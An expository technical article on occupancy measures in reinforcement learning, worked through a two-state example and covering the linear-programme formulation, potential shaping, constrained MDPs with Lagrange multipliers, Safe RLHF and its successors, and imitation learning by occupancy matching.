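# Occupancy measures in reward specification: what they clarify and what they hide

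## What an occupancy measure is

An occupancy measure is a table of how often, on average, a decision-maker takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The idea comes from operations research. Reinforcement learning researchers now use it to study what happens when an agent optimises a reward that does not quite match what its designer wanted.

In reinforcement learning, a designer scores behaviour with a numerical reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. The true reward is the one the designer intends, and a proxy reward is one the algorithm optimises in its place, often because nobody could write down the true one. A misspecification is any difference between the two rewards, or between the assumed and actual form of the objective, that can change which behaviour scores highest. Optimising the proxy in a way that lowers the true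 score is usually called reward hacking.

Occupancy measures are useful because they turn the total score into a weighted sum. Each way of behaving becomes a point in a geometric figure, each reward becomes a direction, and optimising a reward means finding the figure's farthest point in that direction.

### States, actions and return

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution ν over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The process is Markov because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

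A stationary policy π gives action probabilities π(a|s) from the current state alone, with no reference to time or history. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current transition. In the simplest case it is a number R(s,a) for each state-action pair. The return of a policy is then

J(π) = (1−γ) · E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

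where E is the average over everything random in the policy and the process. The factor (1−γ) makes the weights on the successive steps add up to 1, so a reward of 1 at every step has a return of exactly 1.

A small example illustrates nearly everything that follows. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and move always takes it to the other one. The agent starts in state 1, and γ = 1/2, so the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

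### From time steps to a table

The occupancy measure of a policy collects those weights by state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses this form. The entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains it as averaging out the time variable with a geometric distribution. In the example, this means tossing a fair coin at every step as the agent runs, stopping at the first heads, and writing down the current state and action. The chance of writing down a given pair is its entry in μ.

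Three policies matter most in the example. An agent that always stays puts all its weight on staying in state 1. An agent that moves once and then stays in state 2 puts the first step's weight of 1/2 on moving from state 1 and the remaining 1/2 on staying in state 2. An agent that moves at every step is in state 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so it puts 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 of its weight on moving from state 1 and the other 1/3 on moving from state 2.

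| Policy | 1 stay | 1 move | 2 stay | 2 move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M: move once, then settle | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C: move at every step | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The return follows from this table and the rewards, with no further look at the process. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s,a). Since R(s,a) is the same number at every step and after every history, it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains in front of it is μ(s,a):

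J(π) = Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a)

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* for both discounted returns and undiscounted long-run averages. If the reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, the returns of S, M and C, read from the third column, are 0, 1/2 and 0. The argument needs the reward to be Markov only at the step where R comes out of the sum. A bonus for the first visit to state 2, for instance, can't be taken out of the sum because it has no fixed value per state-action pair.

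### The flow constraints and the polytope

Not every table of non-negative numbers summing to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot spend half its time in state 2 without first getting there. The flow constraints express this, one equation for each state s:

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ) ν(s) + γ · Σ P(s|s',a') μ(s',a')

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s',a'). On the left is the total weight on state s. On the right is the weight from starting there plus the weight from arriving there, discounted by one step. For state 1 in the example the equation reads

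μ(1,stay) + μ(1,move) = 1/2 + 1/2 · [ μ(1,stay) + μ(2,move) ]

because staying in 1 and moving from 2 are the two ways to arrive in state 1. Corner C gives 2/3 on the left and 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3 on the right.

These equations, together with μ(s,a) ≥ 0, are all there is to it. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies them, and every solution is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To recover that policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

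π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,a')

with the sum over all actions a'. If the total is zero the agent never visits the state, and any choice there will do. Corner S, for example, leaves open what the agent would do in state 2.

The set of solutions is called the occupancy polytope. It has flat faces and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the polytope consists of exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, and that it lies in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A|−1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The example has two states and two actions, so this space has two dimensions. Two of the four deterministic policies differ only in state 2 and never leave state 1, so they have the same occupancy measure, S. This makes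 the polytope a triangle with corners S, M and C.

Their proof starts with any occupancy measure, subtracts as much as possible of a deterministic one that uses only actions the current measure uses, rescales the remainder, and repeats. Each round removes at least one action, so the process ends. For example, an agent that picks stay or move with equal probability has the occupancy measure (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8), in the order of the table's columns. Subtracting S and then M leaves C, and the weights are 3/8 on S, 1/4 on M and 3/8 on C.

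Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging policies. The midpoint between S and M is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). The recovery formula gives a policy that moves from state 1 with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, whereas averaging the action probabilities of the two policies would give 1/2. (An agent that tosses a coin at the start and then always follows S or always follows M has the same occupancy measure, so different behaviours can share one.) With a reward of 1 for staying in state 2, the return at the midpoint is 1/4, halfway between the returns of S and M, which are 0 and 1/2. For a policy that moves from state 1 with probability p and stays in state 2 once there, the return is p/(1+p), which is not linear in p. The return is always linear in μ, which is the reason for changing variables.

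### A linear programme from inventory control

Finding an optimal policy now takes a standard form. Choose the numbers μ(s,a) so as to

maximise Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a), subject to the flow constraints and μ(s,a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. If such a problem has a solution, it has one at a corner, and each corner here corresponds to a deterministic policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Other policies can be equally good, and all of them are when the reward is zero everywhere. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the programme has only one unknown per state-action pair and one equation per state, so solving it avoids checking the policies one at a time.

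The formulation dates from around 1960 and came from work on how much stock to order. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), Manne took as unknowns the joint probabilities xᵢⱼ that the state is i and the decision is j. These are occupancy measures, though he didn't use the term. His process ran for ever and he minimised average cost, so there was no discount factor. In the published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), he presented his approach as a possible rival to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which works with equations for the value of each state. He also found the close relation between linear and dynamic programming interesting, whether or not it was useful for computation.

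*Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (Wolfe and Dantzig, 1959) treated the possible stock levels as the states of a Markov process and credited the linear programme to Manne, d'Epenoux and Oliver. Wolfe and Dantzig worried that replacing a discrete choice in each state with continuous weights might produce blends that correspond to no single choice. A lemma showed that some solution puts positive weight on at most one choice per state. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a companion note to Manne's article, reached the same conclusion from the general properties of linear programmes. The discounted version used here goes back to d'Epenoux, whose account in English is *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963).

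Derman (1962) began with all possible decision rules and showed that, for the problems he considered, the optimal ones belong to a smaller class within which linear programming can find them. A historical survey, *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes* (2025), lists this reduction as one of two central facts of the theory, along with Bellman's optimality equations.

### Rewards that rank policies alike

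For reward specification, it is more interesting to hold the polytope fixed and vary the reward. Two rewards can have quite different values and still rank all policies in the same order. The best-known way to produce such a pair is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s') to the reward for each transition from s to s'. Along any path, the discounted added terms are Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁), γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) and so on, which cancel in pairs and leave Φ(s₀). The normalized return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, (1−γ) times the expected potential of the starting state.

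In the example that amount should be Φ(1)/2. The added rewards, in the order of the table, are

( Φ(1)/2, Φ(1) − Φ(2)/2, Φ(2)/2, Φ(2) − Φ(1)/2 )

and weighting them by the three corners gives:

- S: Φ(1)/2.
- M: 1/2 · [Φ(1) − Φ(2)/2] + 1/2 · Φ(2)/2 = Φ(1)/2.
- C: 2/3 · [Φ(1) − Φ(2)/2] + 1/3 · [Φ(2) − Φ(1)/2] = Φ(1)/2.

Every other point of the triangle is a weighted average of these three, so the shift is the same everywhere. If Φ(1) = 0, the returns do not change. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is constant.

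Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's notation makes the reason for the cancellation clear. With Φ(1) = 1 and Φ(2) = 0, the added rewards are (1/2, 1, 0, −1/2), which are the coefficients of the flow constraint for state 1 when all the unknowns are on the left. Potential shaping adds multiples of the flow constraints to the objective. Since every policy satisfies those constraints, this cannot favour one policy over another.

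Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the technique in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, mainly to give learning agents helpful hints without changing which policies are optimal. They also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the MDP, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look optimal.

How much of a reward is left once shaping is out of the way? Write b for μ(2,stay) and c for μ(2,move). The flow constraints fix the other two entries, and every point of the triangle has the form

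μ = (1, 0, 0, 0) + b · (−2, 1, 1, 0) + c · (−3, 2, 0, 1)

so that the return is R(1,stay) + b·g + c·h, with

g = R(1,move) + R(2,stay) − 2R(1,stay)
h = 2R(1,move) + R(2,move) − 3R(1,stay)

The first term is the same for all policies, so although a reward has four numbers, the ranking of policies depends only on g and h. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The earlier reward (0, 0, 1, 0), which is nonzero only for staying in state 2, has g = 1 and h = 0. So does (0, −1, 2, 2), which gives a reward of −1 for leaving state 1 and a reward of 2 for any action in state 2. This second reward is the first plus shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2, and the returns of S, M and C are 0, 1/2 and 0 under both. They are the same even though the second reward seems to describe an agent that should be indifferent between staying and moving once it is in state 2.

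Any reward splits into a part parallel to the plane of the triangle and a part perpendicular to it. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the parallel part is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4). The perpendicular part, (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4), is potential shaping with Φ(1) = 0.4 and Φ(2) = 0.6. The perpendicular part is always potential shaping, so only the parallel part affects the ranking of policies, and multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues show more generally that two rewards induce the same ordering of policies exactly when the angle between their projections is zero.

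### Conventions, and the environment behind the polytope

Some differences between papers are harmless. The occupancy measure appears as η, d or ω as well as μ. Karwowski and colleagues leave out the factor (1−γ), so their entries sum to 1/(1−γ), which would double every number in the table above. The factor should cancel when one recovers a policy from its occupancy measure. (The recovery formula in their paper has an extra (1−γ) in it, which must be a slip, since the action probabilities would then not sum to 1.)

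*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on the next state too, as R(s,a,s'), and writes shaping with the opposite sign, which only replaces Φ by −Φ. A designer can then move reward between the possible next states without changing any policy's expected return, as long as the average reward for each state-action pair stays the same. The paper calls this S'-redistribution. Its criterion, taken from earlier work by Skalse and Abate, is that two rewards order policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, provided the agent can reach every state. Averaging over next states turns R(s,a,s') into R(s,a) and removes the extra freedom, but the average depends on the transition probabilities of a particular environment.

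The polytope also depends on the transition law and the starting distribution, since both appear in its flow constraints. The starting distribution appears only in the constant term, so changing it shifts the plane without tilting it and doesn't change the harmless directions. It can still change the polytope's shape. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its action in state 2 always affects the occupancy measure. The two policies that coincided at S then have different occupancy measures, and the triangle becomes a quadrilateral.

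Changing the transition law tilts the plane, which is more serious. Suppose the reward table is (0, −2, 2, 4). This is pure shaping, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4, and all three corners have return 0, just as they would with no reward at all. Now let moves out of state 1 fail half the time. An agent that keeps trying to move until it reaches state 2, then stays there, has the occupancy measure (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) and return −4/3 + 2/3 = −2/3. Always staying in state 1 still has return 0. The same reward table gave every policy the same return in the first environment, but now makes it better never to leave state 1.

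## Optimising a reward under a limit on expected cost

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal without doing too much damage can either subtract a penalty for damage from the reward or leave the reward alone and cap the damage. A constrained MDP does the latter by adding one or more cost functions Cᵢ(s,a), each with a limit dᵢ. The task is to find the highest return among the policies whose expected discounted costs stay within the limits. This is the standard form of safe reinforcement learning, and its basic reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains Altman's main results and argues that constrained MDPs are useful in practice because he thinks most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. One of his examples is autonomous car software, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

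### Cutting the polytope

An expected cost, normalised by (1−γ) like the return, is the weighted sum Σ μ(s,a)Cᵢ(s,a). The problem is therefore still the linear programme of the previous section, with one extra inequality for each limit, requiring this sum to be at most dᵢ. Each inequality cuts the occupancy polytope with a plane and removes the occupancy measures whose expected cost is above the limit.

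In the two-state example, let the reward be 1 for staying in state 2, let the cost be 1 for moving out of state 1, and set the limit at 1/4. The costs of S, M and C are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so the limit rules out M and C. This leaves a smaller triangle with corners S, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) and (5/8, 1/4, 0, 1/8). Their returns are 0, 1/4 and 0, so the optimum is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the midpoint between S and M.

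No deterministic stationary policy has this occupancy measure. The only such policy within the limit is S, and its return is 0. The old corners came from deterministic policies, but the cut adds new corners partway along the old edges, and a stationary policy can only reach those by randomising. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that with n limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states. Checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the limits is NP-hard, but if randomisation is allowed, the same check is a linear programme.

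The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start, which never happens without limits. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Moving out of state 1 at once now costs 1/2 in half of the runs and nothing in the others, for an average of 1/4. The best policy therefore moves from state 1 with probability 1, instead of 1/3 as before, even though nothing about state 1 has changed. Runs that start in state 2 incur no cost, so runs that start in state 1 can incur more without the average exceeding the limit.

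### Multipliers as prices

The standard way to solve such a problem replaces each limit with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. With one limit d and a price λ ≥ 0, the new objective is

L(μ,λ) = Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a) − λ · [ Σ μ(s,a) C(s,a) − d ]

L subtracts λ from the return for each unit of expected cost above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. For any occupancy measure within the limit, L is therefore at least the return, so for every λ ≥ 0 the maximum of L over the whole polytope is an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. Strong duality means the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum, and for a linear programme like this one it holds whenever some policy meets the limit.

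In the example, L is λ/4 at S, 1/2 − λ/4 at M and −5λ/12 at C. The upper bound is the larger of the first two. It is lowest where they cross, at λ = 1, where it equals 1/4, the return found above. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is loosened. For any limit between 0 and 1/2, the best return equals the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.01. Above 1/2, the agent can follow M, and the multiplier drops to 0.

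Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward doesn't guarantee that the limit is met, even when λ is the correct multiplier. At λ = 1 the penalised reward is (0, −1, 1, 0), which gives returns of 0 for S, −1/2 + 1/2 = 0 for M and −2/3 for C. S and M tie, along with every point on the edge between them, so an algorithm that optimises this reward may well output M, whose expected cost is twice the limit. Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help, because S is the only optimum when λ is slightly above 1 and M is the only one when it is slightly below. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme example with one state and two actions, in which the correct multiplier makes the penalised reward zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit.

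One repair, used by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, is to subtract a strictly convex function of μ from the return, such as a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The optimum is then unique, and they prove that the penalised reward with the right multiplier has exactly the same solution as the constrained problem. The proof needs Slater's condition, which here means that some occupancy measure has all its entries positive and stays strictly within every limit.

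Another repair is to keep adjusting the multiplier on the cost during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the example, this can cause a cycle. When the multiplier is below 1, the agent follows M, which breaks the limit and pushes the multiplier up. Once the multiplier passes 1, the agent follows S, and the multiplier falls again. Szepesvári simulated a similar one-state problem and found that only the variable with the slower updates settled down. Nearly all the papers he knew that ran the two updates at different speeds had updated the multiplier more slowly, which leaves the policy swinging between its extremes. He recommends updating the policy more slowly instead, though he had not seen a complete analysis of this approach. Milosevic and Scherf also point out that the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure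 is highly non-convex, so results that rely on convexity may not apply.

### Three behaviours with one occupancy measure

The optimum (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) is a single point of the polytope, but an agent can reach it in quite different ways:

- Toss once: the agent flips a fair coin at the start and follows S or M from then on.
- Keep trying: in state 1 the agent moves with probability 1/3 at each step, and once in state 2 it stays there.
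- Wait: the agent stays for one step, moves at the next, and then stays in state 2.

"Keep trying" is the stationary policy that the recovery formula gives. "Wait" is deterministic, but it depends on the time step, because the agent takes different actions in state 1 at steps 0 and 1.

The agents differ in the cost of a single run. A move out of state 1 costs 1/2 at step 0, 1/4 at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, and so on. An agent that tosses once incurs a cost of 1/2 or 0, with equal probability. An agent that keeps trying incurs a cost of 1/2 with probability 1/3, 1/4 with probability 2/9, 1/8 with probability 4/27, and so on. An agent that waits incurs a cost of 1/4 in every run.

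| Behaviour | Average cost | Runs costing more than 1/4 | Average cost of the worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Keep trying | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Wait | 1/4 | none | 1/4 |

A limit on expected cost can't distinguish these behaviours, because expected cost depends only on μ, which is the same for all three. They differ in their trajectory distributions, which give the probability of each whole sequence of states and actions.

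The choice among them affects how much randomisation is needed, as well as safety. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that some optimal policy always keeps the randomisation along any one run within a bound set by the number of limits, whereas a stationary optimal policy may have to randomise indefinitely. Tossing once stays within the bound, because it means moving with probability 1/2 at step 0 and staying put ever after. It is also the worst of the three for anyone who cares about individual runs. Szepesvári remarks that any randomisation can be hard to justify, because if a die decides what each customer of a website sees, the operator will face questions about accountability and explainability.

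### Limits on single runs

If costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average cost gives some protection against high-cost runs. With an average of 1/4, at most half of the runs can have a cost of 1/2 or more. This protection is weak, however, because tossing once reaches exactly that bound.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds some threshold. Allowing at most 40% of runs to cost more than 1/4 rules out tossing once and leaves the other two behaviours. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction of runs, and the last column of the table gives it for the worst half. A CVaR limit of 0.3 would leave only waiting. Neither the probability nor the CVaR is a function of μ, so neither fits into the linear programme above.

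We can return to occupancy measures by enlarging the state. *Saute RL* (2022), a method for agents trained with deep learning, adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes and requires the limit to hold with probability one. In the example, we can measure the budget in units of the current step, so that a move out of state 1 always costs 1/2. The budget starts at 1/4 and doubles with each step the agent waits, because each step counts for half as much as the one before. The budget is too small for a move at step 0 but large enough at step 1, so waiting is now a stationary policy that moves as soon as the budget reaches 1/2. The three behaviours also have different occupancy measures in the larger MDP. The entry for moving out of state 1 with a budget of 1/4 is 1/4 for tossing once, 1/6 for trying repeatedly and 0 for waiting.

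This approach enlarges the state space and can also reduce return. If the limit is raised to 1/3, an agent that only has to respect it on average can reach a return of 1/3, but an agent that has to respect it in every run still can't move before step 1, so its return remains 1/4. *Saute RL* acknowledges that a limit with probability one can be too restrictive. An advantage of the method is that training can start from randomly chosen budgets, so that a single agent learns safe policies for all of them. The method does not prevent violations during training, but a follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce them.

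### Safe RLHF and its successors

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, the occupancy measure of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt.

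*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost limit to this problem. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful responses tend to score above zero and safe ones below.

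Their first formulation requires every response to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead, with an adjustable margin. This weakens the limit more than it would in the two-state example, because these costs can be negative. Very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others, so limiting the average does not bound the share of harmful responses.

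Training alternated between updating the language model with PPO and updating the multiplier. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this procedure PPO-Lagrangian. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds. The share of its responses to evaluation prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was about 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. The constraint accounts for only part of this improvement, since each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke failures.

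A more direct test compared the constraint with a fixed penalty at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also penalises the model for moving far from a reference model. That penalty is strictly convex, so by duality some fixed weight should lead to the same optimum as the limit if optimisation is exact. The adjustable multiplier probably helps by finding a good weight and by steering the training as it does so. The seven weights were widely spaced, so a better one may lie between them, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty.

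Other successors change the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit with one that holds with high probability. This addresses the risk that training on finite data produces a model whose average cost is too high, but not how the cost is spread over individual responses.

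*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second question. Its method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, level by level from the lowest-cost responses to the highest-cost, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost responses gives a CVaR version. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the trained cost model judged 97% of the CVaR version's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before reinforcement learning. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, and a limit on average cost would not account for that lower tail cost.

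But the advantage is modest. Two of the seven versions, including the one that weights all levels equally, had a smaller share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The cost model used in training also judged these responses. HarmBench is a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a different language model judged the responses to it. There, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and lost on 24.9%, with a spread of about seven points between training runs. The CVaR version also scored lower on helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead keeps the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost only while the model generates text.

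### Limits and exchange rates

One objection is that constraints only move the specification problem, since somebody still has to define the cost and choose the limit, and either can be wrong even if the limit is perfectly enforced. In Safe RLHF, the cost is itself a learned proxy. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched human harmlessness rankings on 70.44% of test pairs and the safety labels on 85.83% of responses.

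The usual reply is that a limit can be easier to state than an exchange rate. A designer may know how many collisions are tolerable without knowing how many minutes of delay one collision is worth. Some evidence supports the related claim that people judge the two goals better separately. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall preference.

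Exchange rates also depend on the environment, whereas limits don't. Suppose moves out of state 1 fail half the time, as in the last example of the previous section. Each unit of cost now yields half as much time in state 2, so the best return under the limit of 1/4 falls to 1/8 and the multiplier falls from 1 to 1/2. A designer who kept the limit would only have to solve the problem again, but one who had built the penalty into the reward using the old multiplier of 1 would get an agent that never moves. In their work on inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward with the penalty already included need not carry over to new transition laws or new limits.

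The reply is convincing when the cost is in units that people understand, such as collisions or money. It is much weaker when the cost is learned. Chittepu and colleagues required an improvement of 10 over the reference model, whose average cost was about 0, so they set the limit for Safe RLHF at −10. Ten units of a cost model's output have no meaning outside that model, so choosing that number is hardly easier than choosing an exchange rate.

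## Imitating an expert by matching occupancy

Limits and penalties both require the designer to supply numbers, and for some tasks nobody can. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how to trade off following distance, speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. Demonstrating the task is easier, so imitation learning starts from recorded runs of an expert and looks for a policy that does about as well, without anyone having to state the reward.

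### The return-gap bound

Let μ_E be the expert's occupancy measure and μ the imitator's. For any Markov reward R, their returns differ by the sum of [μ_E(s,a) − μ(s,a)] · R(s,a) over all pairs. No term can exceed the absolute difference in occupancy times the largest absolute reward, so

|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ max|R| · ‖μ_E − μ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The bound covers every reward of a given size at once, so the imitator need not know which one the expert had in mind. It is also tight. A reward of +1 wherever the expert has more weight and −1 wherever the imitator has more turns it into an equality. For rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is half as large, because both tables sum to 1 and subtracting 1/2 from every reward leaves the gap unchanged.

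In the two-state example, suppose the states are rooms and the expert is a guard who patrols by moving at every step. The guard's policy is corner C, with occupancy measure (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3). An imitator with occupancy measure (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) is at distance 4/3 from the guard. If the true reward is 1 for every move, the guard's return is 1 and the imitator's is 1/3. The gap of 2/3 is the largest that the bound allows for rewards between 0 and 1.

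### Why copying actions can go wrong

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no access to the environment. Its weakness is that the imitator's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

Suppose the expert always stays in state 1, so the demonstrations contain nothing about state 2. Let γ = 0.99, which makes runs effectively about 100 steps long. Two clones each leave state 1 by mistake 1% of the time. One returns from state 2 at once, and the other stays there. They look equally good on the expert's data, but the first has about 1% of its weight in state 2 and the second about 50%. Their distances from the expert's occupancy measure are 0.04 and 1.0. Comparing occupancy measures distinguishes the two clones, but it requires either running them or knowing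 the transition probabilities.

While errors are rare, the second clone loses a share of its time roughly equal to its error rate times the length of the run, so the total reward it loses grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a quadratic bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* and proposed training over several episodes in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner.

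*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revised this account by studying cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. This loss adds up over a demonstration. A clone with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 steps of the expert's behaviour, so its loss on those steps is about 1. Even small error rates therefore become noticeable in long demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic and the same policy applies at every step, the total reward lost grows only linearly with the length of the run. Without further assumptions, even an algorithm that can query the expert during training cannot do better. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward rescaled to a fixed range, the clone's reward shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the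 length of the run.

Growth is still quadratic in the worst case if the learner fits a separate policy for each time step, or if the expert randomises. The main results also assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. So compounding errors are a real risk, but they are a weaker general argument against cloning than the 2010 bound suggested.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w₁φ₁ + … + w_kφ_k, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In driving, a feature might indicate a collision or the current lane. The expectation of a feature is its average under the occupancy measure, and the return is the same weighted sum of these expectations. An imitator with the expert's feature expectations therefore has the expert's return, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm works as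 follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise find an optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations is close to the expert's. The imitator draws one policy from the list at the start of each run, using those weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout.

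Suppose the guard is the expert and the only feature is presence in room 2, for which the guard's expectation is 1/3. The algorithm starts from S, whose expectation is 0, gives the feature a positive weight, and finds M, whose expectation is 1/2. No weight now gives the expert a higher score than both S and M, so the search ends. The average with 1/3 on S and 2/3 on M matches the guard's expectation, and its occupancy measure is the (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) of the earlier example. This imitator spends as much time in room 2 as the guard but never patrols. With a second feature for moving, the algorithm would find C in the first round.

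The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, k, not the number of states. In normalised units, 2k/ε² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1−δ. This bound is cautious. It gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, whereas Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, also with 15 features, used a single two-minute demonstration for each driving style. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward.

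### A linear programme for imitation

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated search for optimal policies with a single linear programme. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards R₁, …, R_k, with no negative weights. Writing V_i for the expert's estimated return under R_i, the programme is

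maximise B, subject to Σ μ(s,a)R_i(s,a) − V_i ≥ B for every i, the flow constraints and μ(s,a) ≥ 0.

B is the imitator's smallest advantage over the expert on any basis reward. Its optimal value cannot be negative, except through errors in estimating V_i, because μ_E itself is one of the choices. The recovery formula then turns the solution into a stationary policy.

If the weights can't be negative, a higher value on every basis reward is never worse, so the imitator can improve on a bad expert. Suppose the expert chooses between stay and move at random, with occupancy measure (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). One basis reward is 1 for staying in state 2, and the other is 1 for staying in either state. The programme's solution is (3/8, 5/16, 5/16, 0), which beats the expert by 3/16 on both basis rewards and therefore on every weighted average of the two.

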